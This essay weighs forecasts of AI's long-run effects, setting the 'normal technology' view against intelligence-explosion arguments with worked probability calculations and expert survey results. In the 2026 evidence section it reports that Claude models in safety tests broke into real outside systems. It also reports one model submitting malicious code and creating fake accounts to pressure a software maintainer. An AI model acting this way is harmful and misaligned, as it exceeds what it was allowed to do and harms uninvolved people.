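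MacAskill's later estimates are also far less skeptical. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...* (2025), he gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would start within ten years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expected about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by variance, to be settled by 2100. If that uncertainty were settled evenly over ten million centuries, each century would settle one ten-millionth of it.

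Most of that third comes from things other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, lists possible causes including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. MacAskill is not confident that any of these will happen.

MacAskill's new view leaves open whether to spend or save, because a century can decide a great deal even if the people living in it have little idea how to improve the result. But on his estimates, a saver might have to wait years instead of centuries. Forethought's *Follow our research* lists a July 2026 discussion between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson on whether large donors should save for the intelligence explosion.

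### Three ways to be early

People who call the present early may mean early in human history, in the growth of knowledge or in the development of AI. Each meaning has different consequences for a forecast.

Whether we are early in human history depends on how long humanity lasts. If it survives for a billion years, we live in roughly the first 0.02% of its existence. If it dies out in 2100, we live almost at the end. Being early would make a catastrophe worse, because more people would never get to exist, but it gives no reason to expect one in this century rather than the next.

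We are early in the growth of knowledge if people will one day understand far more than we do. Parfit believed this about ethics, which he thought had only recently begun to develop free of religion. MacAskill pointed out that this view is in tension with Parfit's claim that we live at the hinge of history, because people with so much left to learn may not be the best ones to make permanent decisions. If we are early, forecasters also have reason to give wide ranges. Someone in 1900 could not have included nuclear winter in a forecast, and a forecast made today probably leaves out something equally serious.

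AI development began only in the 1950s, and Karnofsky points to this short record in reply to people who say that decades of failure make success unlikely. In 2021, researchers had been trying for about 65 years. From that alone, Laplace's rule would give a 54% chance of success by 2100, compared with less than 1% after 10,000 years of failure. A more careful Open Philanthropy analysis considered how much effort had gone into AI but almost nothing about how well the research was going. It estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

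This last kind of earliness can end quickly, because effort can accumulate much faster than years pass. If spending on AI doubles every year, each year's spending is greater than that of all earlier years combined. But if AI took 1% of world output and its share tripled every two years, it would take up the whole economy in a little over eight years. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, and if AI still could not do most human work by the time it slowed, a forecaster should expect slower progress afterward.

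## Deciding how closely AI resembles earlier technologies

A base rate from past technologies should count heavily in an AI forecast only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter. Comparing them feature by feature is more useful than saying that AI is like electricity or the atomic bomb, because any two inventions are alike in some respects.

| Feature | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 |
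|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | Gradual, over decades | One enormous jump, then hydrogen bombs within ten years | Large gains every year |
| Speed of adoption | Decades | Three weeks from first test to first use; nine states have them now | Many people try it quickly, but workplaces change slowly |
| Generality | Nearly the whole economy | War and deterrence | Most work that people do on a computer |
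| Acts on its own | No | No | Yes, sometimes for long periods |
| Concentration of control | Many towns and firms | A few governments | A few leading companies, with rivals months behind |
| Reversibility | A town in 1890 could go back to gas | States can dismantle bombs but can't undo a nuclear war | A company can withdraw its model, but not copies that others have downloaded |
| Speeds up its own development | Slightly | Hardly at all | Yes, and increasingly |

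These features affect different parts of a forecast. Generality mainly affects magnitude, since a technology that changes every industry has larger effects than one that changes only warfare. Speed and reversibility affect outcome spread. If people adopt a technology slowly and can give it up, they have time to notice and correct their mistakes. Concentration of control affects leverage. When a few companies lead, a few people could slow the technology down, but a few could also use it to seize power.

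Electricity and nuclear weapons differ on five of the seven features, so a reference class that contains both is already very mixed. On those five, AI is close to one of them or falls between them. It clearly differs from both only in acting on its own and in speeding up its own development. Past machines offer little evidence about the effects of those two features, which is one reason some forecasters compare AI to newly dominant species instead.

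### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for comparing AI to ordinary inventions is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will transform the economy over decades. Their use of the word also covers major technologies such as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this gradual, controllable path as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so a forecaster could accept their median and still give a serious chance to something much better or much worse.

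Their argument depends on the steps between a better AI model and a changed economy. People have to invent a method, turn it into a product, get others to use it, and then reorganize work, and sometimes the law, around it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates these stages with programming. Language models came first, then code editors that use them, and then individuals began making simple apps with those editors. The last stage would be software that people tailor closely to themselves.

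Each stage has its own maximum speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

Where errors can do serious harm, adoption can lag even further behind. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organizations use statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old formulas. Organizations have good reasons to be cautious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs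 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Because antibiotics are a treatment for sepsis, this input made the tool look more accurate in tests, but it didn't help detect sepsis in patients whom nobody had diagnosed.

Figures on how many people use a technology can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The personal computer had reached 20% of adults after three years, but it cost far more than a chatbot account, and its early owners may have used it more. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

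In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that a sudden breakthrough in AI models should not cast doubt on their view, because they expect slow effects even if the models improve rapidly. Test scores therefore can't easily refute it. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They also made two riskier predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled teams are already close to the limit that chance sets on such tasks. A few years of forecasting tournaments could test the first prediction.

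### Slow adoption and catastrophic risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

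They doubt that an AI system could reach a position to cause such a disaster. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more important work. A system might instead behave well until it had enough power to misbehave, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. Their analysis excludes military AI.

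The fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the air was speculative in this sense, yet anyone deciding whether to go ahead with the test still needed to know how likely that was. Speculative risks are worth studying, and Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend more research, but a risk isn't necessarily small because it is speculative. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a group of AI forecasters disputes six parts of their argument, including the category of speculative risk.

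Narayanan and Kapoor also refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they see no useful reference class. Yet they use electricity and the computer as precedents for how fast AI will spread. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because hundreds of technologies have spread through economies and none has caused extinction. But their strongest evidence therefore concerns jobs and productivity, not safety. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies, since even a very unusual technology could have gradual effects at first.

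The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but rejects their view of safety. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that attackers can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it. It relies instead on defenders using AI to find weaknesses first, and on governments making society more resilient. So even by their own account, electricity is a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

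### A century of progress in ten years

Unlike electricity, AI may come to do research, including research on AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

The argument begins with growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these amount to more than a tenfold yearly gain, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that running a model of fixed ability becomes cheaper at about the same rate. Prices support this. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens, which are short pieces of text. Less than three years later, a better model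 cost about $0.04. The computing power available to run models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow by a factor of

10 × 2.5 = 25 a year

A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. One cited study implies that training must become four times as efficient for running costs to halve. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would then cut running costs only 3.2-fold, and the number of AI researchers would grow eightfold a year rather than 25-fold.

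These rates have little effect on total research while AI does only a small share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's research effort to match that of all human researchers within twenty years, and think it could happen well within ten. AI's share would grow quickly. If the equivalent of 100,000 expert AI researchers increased 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

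A technology can speed up its own improvement, as AI might, without causing an explosion. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved trips to the library for researchers, including the engineers designing the next photocopier, but the effect soon faded. AI progress could fade in the same way. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled performance, the next raised it by 50%, the next by 25% and so on, the total gain would never reach fivefold. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is about as likely as not, but their main conclusion does not require it.

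To turn research effort into technological progress, they use a formula from growth economics:

yearly growth in technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology reached, and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling their number makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. The exponent of −2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so once technology has doubled, the same effort produces growth only about a fifth as fast.

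With research effort growing by 4% a year, the formula gives steady technological growth of 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times faster for a decade, effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year:

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

In the conservative scenario, training runs can no longer keep getting larger and AI does not speed up its own progress. Once AI matches human researchers, research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That amounts to more than 300 years of progress under the formula.

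The argument is weakest on work that thinking cannot replace. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, use simulations, and make rapid progress in fields such as mathematics that need few experiments. They raise the required increase in effort from about 600-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a large margin.

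But the size of that margin depends on the formula. They also consider one in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the speed of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case is less clear on these assumptions. If a fifth of the time in a typical project goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, the project would be only five times faster even if the thinking took no time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits of this kind to be severe, so the two sides disagree about something measurable.

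If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, faster progress would also widen the range of outcomes, because people would not think or negotiate any faster. If events had moved ten times as fast, President Kennedy would have had 17 hours instead of a week to deliberate over the missiles in Cuba. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

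### Testing both views on 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. About a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for that model and scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three others.

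Completing freelance projects is a much better test of usefulness than passing an exam. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that passing the bar exam shows little about whether AI can practice law, and they called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents. Unreliability fell faster than their essay suggested. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected companies to close the gap between test scores and useful work because the rewards were so large. Still, the best model failed on most projects, and completing a freelance project is easier than reorganizing a company.

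AI also does more AI research than it used to. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI met its goal of an automated "research intern" in September and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

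*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That doesn't mean research was going four times as fast, since agents still failed at many tasks and people had to choose what to work on. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the acceleration seriously enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

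MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on this kind of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to take over AI research gradually, and a doubling in seven months might still count as gradual. But in the 2025 guide they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that could improve itself without people, and that judgment now looks less certain. Neither side's main claim has been fully tested, because AI has not yet matched human researchers overall.

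Safety tests produced more troubling evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

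The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

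Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that testers found these faults and that newer Claude models attacked less, much as the two expected would happen with a robot that steals paperclips. But they also argued that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, and these models reached outside systems during tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, though their argument about the speed of research doesn't specifically predict break-ins.

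Employment has changed much less than AI's abilities. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young ...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI.

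Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow and uneven effects like these. OpenAI similarly observed in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that everyday life had barely changed after computers learned to hold a conversation. The employment studies are evidence against forecasts of immediate mass unemployment, but only weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect the great acceleration to begin after AI matches human researchers.

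| Evidence from 2026 | Normal technology | Intelligence explosion | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5% to 41.3% | Compatible, but faster than the essay suggested | Expected | Intelligence explosion, moderately |
| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks | Expected gradual automation, with self-improvement far off | Expected | Intelligence explosion, somewhat |
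| Models break into outside systems during tests | Expected early tests to reveal faults, but expected harm to come from deployment | Listed loss of control as a danger, without predicting break-ins | Neither on speed; weakens the normal view on safety |
| Mixed effects on employment | Expected | Compatible | Normal technology, slightly |

### The argument over reference classes

Some of the disagreement is about how to use the past at all. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) complained that people cite similar past cases to end an argument instead of to improve a forecast. He accepted that the method works for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually did. Asking when they had finished last time would have given a better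 forecast than asking about their plans.

Yudkowsky argued that forecasting a new essay from past ones works because the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Forecasts of self-improving AI fail this test, and people can choose almost any class of past events for comparison, a habit Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user put AI among prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson put it among the great changes in growth, which implies that the economy will speed up enormously. Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of life and the point at which human design began to work alongside evolution, which implies that anyone who expects continuity will be far too cautious. After the event, people could say that whichever class had given the right answer was obviously the right one.

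Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He thought outside and inside views differ in degree. An outside view relies on simple, visible features that have proved useful before, while an inside view relies on less familiar concepts and longer chains of reasoning. Hanson wanted to know how well others had done with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair question, because a causal argument can be as selective as a choice of reference class, and its mistakes may be harder to see.

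In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing list exchange, one writer proposed collecting every case in which someone predicted an event that they said was unlike anything before it, and counting how often those predictions came true. Another replied that if no reference class is obvious, you can't invent one and call the result an outside view. The count would still be useful, but it would mainly measure how reliable such predictors are, and could not distinguish a well-supported claim about AI from a badly supported one.

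Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is fundamentally about history, not the technology. They trace it partly to different assumptions about how far ahead to forecast and what shape technological progress takes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he thinks each new one takes over from the last and improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. A skeptic can see the same inventions as separate technologies that each reached a limit.

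This explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI will follow established patterns unless specific evidence shows otherwise, while MacAskill and Moorhouse extend recent growth rates well beyond anything in the record. But Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and some of the disagreement has since become easier to test. Researchers don't need a theory of history to measure how many freelance projects AI completes, how quickly employers change their hiring, and how much of a research project is spent waiting for experiments.

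### Turning a difference into a number

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked Hanson for a likelihood ratio, which is a good way to avoid reference class tennis. A forecaster can start from a stated class and ask how much each difference between AI and that class should change the forecast, instead of arguing over whether AI is "like" the past. For a forecast of disaster, the ratio is how common a feature is among technologies that lead to disaster, divided by how common it is among the rest.

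Many differences have a likelihood ratio of one, so they don't change the probability of disaster. For example, AI runs on computer chips and electricity ran through copper wires, but that difference has no bearing on danger. The capacity to act on its own probably matters. If a forecaster thinks 60% of disastrous technologies would have this capacity, compared with 20% of the others, the ratio is three. With a hypothetical base rate of 5%, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of disaster of about 14%. Slow adoption would have a ratio below one if it gives people time to correct mistakes.

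No earlier machine acted on its own to any great extent, so the 60% and 20% must come from an argument about how disasters happen. A forecaster should therefore try other values. If the 60% were 30%, the probability would be about 7%.

The easiest mistake is to count related features as if they were independent. Suppose the forecaster also assigns a ratio of two to AI speeding up its own development. Multiplying this by the earlier ratio of three gives six, and a probability of 24%. But technologies that act on their own may usually speed up their own development too, whether or not they are dangerous. Suppose that among technologies that act on their own, 80% of the disastrous ones and 70% of the others have this second feature. The forecaster should then multiply by only 80/70, or about 1.14, instead of two, which gives a probability of about 15%.

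The reference class may also already account for a difference between AI and earlier technologies. A forecaster who takes a base rate from the species that humans displaced is already using cases where the newcomer acts on its own, so raising the estimate because AI acts on its own would count the same fact twice. Similarly, Freitas-Groff's class contains only earlier inventions that looked threatening. AI belongs in that class because experts fear it, so their fear should raise the estimate further only if it is stronger or better founded than the fear of the other inventions was.

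The evidence from 2026 needs the same care. Suppose the jump in the Remote Labor Index was three times as likely if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right as if Narayanan and Kapoor are, and OpenAI's research results, taken alone, were twice as likely. Both reflect the same improvement in AI models, so the first result would have made the second less surprising on either view. The combined ratio is therefore probably closer to three than to six, the product of the two ratios. The employment studies are more independent of these results because they measure what employers did, not what the models could do. The three studies are less independent of one another because they cover roughly the same years, when employers had many other reasons to hire fewer young people.

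## Combining the evidence into a forecast of AI outcomes

A forecaster who can't decide which past technologies AI resembles can describe a few cases, estimate the risk in each, and weight each estimate by how likely its case seems. The numbers in the worked example here are all illustrative, and the forecast runs to 2100.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will resemble an ordinary general-purpose technology such as electricity, a 35% chance that it will bring a transition on the scale of industrialization, and a 15% chance that it will have no close precedent. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0.1% in the ordinary case, 1% in the industrial case and 10% in the unprecedented case. The total is

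(0.5 × 0.1%) + (0.35 × 1%) + (0.15 × 10%) = 0.05% + 0.35% + 1.5% = 1.9%

The forecaster thinks the unprecedented case probably won't happen, but it accounts for 79% of this total. It is also the least understood case.

Electricity seemed to carry no such risk, so even the 0.1% figure allows for some unforeseen harm. The 1% figure is higher than the risk from farming or early industry because a badly handled transition could now involve nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. The 10% figure is little more than a judgment, and it is near the top of Freitas-Groff's range of priors.

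The weights already reflect how AI differs from earlier technologies, so the forecaster shouldn't adjust the total for those differences again.

### Which inputs matter most

In the table, one input changes at a time. When the chance of the unprecedented case changes, the other two cases split the remaining probability in the same ratio as before.

| Input | Low value | Total risk | High value | Total risk |
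|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk in the ordinary case | 0.01% | 1.9% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Extinction risk in the industrial case | 0.1% | 1.6% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Extinction risk in the unprecedented case | 1% | 0.6% | 50% | 7.9% |
| Chance of the unprecedented case | 5% | 0.9% | 40% | 4.3% |

A hundredfold change in the ordinary risk moves the total by only half a percentage point, so a forecaster would learn little about extinction by studying past technologies such as electricity more closely. Varying the unprecedented risk changes the total by more than seven points. No base rate can determine that risk, so the forecaster has to rely on arguments about how AI might escape control or how people might misuse it.

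A forecaster can also go wrong by choosing 10% because it looks like a sensible middle value. If they think the true risk in the unprecedented case is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, they should use the average, 25.5%, and the total becomes 4.2%.

Leaving out the unprecedented case because nobody can estimate it means assuming that an unprecedented technology would be no more dangerous, on average, than those in the other two cases. That is a strong assumption to make without an estimate. The remaining two cases would then give a total of 0.47%.

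### Adding the good outcomes

The 1.9% describes only one end of the forecast, so the forecaster also needs to define a very good outcome. In this example, abundance means that output per person reaches at least 20 times today's level by 2100, which would take growth of about 4% a year. Growth at the old American trend of 1.9% a year would give only a fourfold rise. A lasting disaster means an outcome short of extinction that people could not reverse, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

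| Case | Chance of the case | Extinction | Lasting disaster | Something in between | Abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 97% | 2% |
| Industrial | 35% | 1% | 4% | 65% | 30% |
| Unprecedented | 15% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| All cases combined | 100% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 75% | 19% |

On these numbers, abundance is ten times as likely as extinction. More than half the chance of abundance comes from the industrial case, so the forecaster can be fairly hopeful without believing AI is unprecedented. Evidence for the unprecedented case would raise the chances of both abundance and disaster.

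An average conceals most of this. Suppose output per person ends up at 40 times today's level with abundance, four times in the middling outcomes, the same as today after a lasting disaster, and zero after extinction. The average is

(0.19 × 40) + (0.75 × 4) + (0.041 × 1) + (0.019 × 0) ≈ 10.6

None of the four outcomes is close to 10.6. A more realistic forecast would spread the probability around each value, but it would still peak near four and near 40, with relatively little in between. A government that planned for a tenfold rise would probably see a much smaller or much larger one.

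The disasters also have little effect on the average. If the forecaster ruled out extinction and lasting disaster and moved the 6% probability assigned to them to the middling outcomes, the average would rise only from 10.6 to 10.8, and the median would stay at four.

### What a large panel of experts expects

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected real forecasts of this kind since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, of whom about 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accuracy on questions that it can later check.

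One question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver proposed in *On the Edge* (2024). Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger effect than the one below. Panelists divide 100% among six levels according to the net impact they expect AI to have had on society by the end of 2040.

In the first round, in summer 2025, experts gave an average of 32% to Level 9 or above, and the public gave 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026:

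| Level | Description | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | A leading windshield wiper, the VCR, credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

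The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide the fairest measure of the change. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Of the 264, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The panel's next two rounds covered AI's harms and benefits.

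The levels correspond loosely to the cases in the worked example. If we treat everything up to Level 8 as ordinary, Level 9 as industrial and Level 10 as unprecedented, the experts' weights are 65%, 24% and 11%. With the same illustrative risks as before, these weights give an extinction risk of 1.4%. The superforecasters' weights give 1.1%. Both estimates are probably too low for a forecast to 2100, because AI could have a modest effect by 2040 and a much larger one later.

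However, the scale measures only the size of the effect, not whether it is good. Human extinction and a permanent end to poverty could both count as Level 10. The 11% could come from optimists, pessimists or people unsure whether the result would be good or bad, so the figure alone can't show how widely the possible outcomes range from good to bad.

The institute also says it will never score this question, because the answer is too subjective. Panelists therefore have less reason to be careful with it than with a question that can be scored, such as one about robot taxis.

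### Forecasts that include both ends

The panel's later rounds fill much of this gap. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert said 1% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Experts attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one. The median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave two of the eight largest democracies under authoritarian rule by 2040.

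The next round covered the benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in a little over seven years. With rapid rather than slow progress, experts also expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million, and American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 instead of 85.

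The same scenario therefore brings a one-in-ten chance of extraordinary growth and a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe that would kill hundreds of millions of people. The two figures are medians from separate surveys, so they may not describe any one person's beliefs, but they show that experts expect faster progress to make both extremes more likely.

The spread also looks wider or narrower depending on what we measure. Average life satisfaction worldwide is now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and experts expected it to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI improves. They noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed it.

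Economists expect smaller effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, economists predicted growth of 3.5% for 2050, with 55% of adults in the labor force instead of today's 62%. These would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before. The economists were also much less certain about outcomes in this scenario. Their forecasts cover growth, work and wealth but not catastrophe, so they describe only part of the range of possible AI outcomes.

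The best older evidence that individuals consider both extremes possible comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### Disagreement and doubt

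A panel's answers can vary because its members disagree or because each is unsure. Suppose two economists forecast growth. They might both give even odds to 2% and 10%, so that they agree but neither knows what will happen. Or one might be certain of 2% and the other of 10%, so one of them must be wrong. In both cases, pooling their forecasts gives even odds of 2% and 10%.

Statisticians can separate the two sources with a standard formula:

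total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of people's average forecasts

In the example, the total variance is 16 in both cases, but it comes entirely from doubt when the economists agree and entirely from disagreement when each is certain. Across the panel's questions that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues found that doubt accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the pooled forecast ran from about 7% to 35%. Doubt accounted for slightly more than half of the variance in that forecast.

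Murphy and colleagues warn that a pooled forecast may not be the most accurate one. Even if every panelist's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, the pooled probabilities generally won't.

Whether a forecast averages opposing views or reflects agreement affects what a forecaster should do next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project with 22 participants. A group of worried experts gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Averaging the two groups equally gives about 10%, which neither believed. If one group turned out to be reasoning badly, the forecast should move most of the way to the other group's number, whereas if everyone had said 10%, there would be no such error to find.

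According to Karger and colleagues, people's disagreements about the economy are mostly about what very capable AI would do, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better AI test scores alone may therefore do little to reduce disagreement among economists.

### Whose forecasts have been accurate

Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing between such groups. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast long-term risks and some nearer events. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, however. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge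 and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated the models more than specialists did.

More recently, most forecasters again underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that treating the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

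This is a good reason to give somewhat less weight to the ordinary case, but a much weaker reason to accept anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group whose median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly right. Three-quarters of the group also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their success with the tests shows that they understood how fast models were improving, but they could still be badly wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

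AI models may soon provide another source of forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The risks in the worked example are all conditional, because each assumes that AI has turned out to be a certain kind of technology.

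### Errors in reading the numbers

Some errors come from misreading the survey question. When the panel began, Murphy and colleagues reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description in 2030. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected the wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Reporting an event's probability based on a question about other people's opinions can signal this error.

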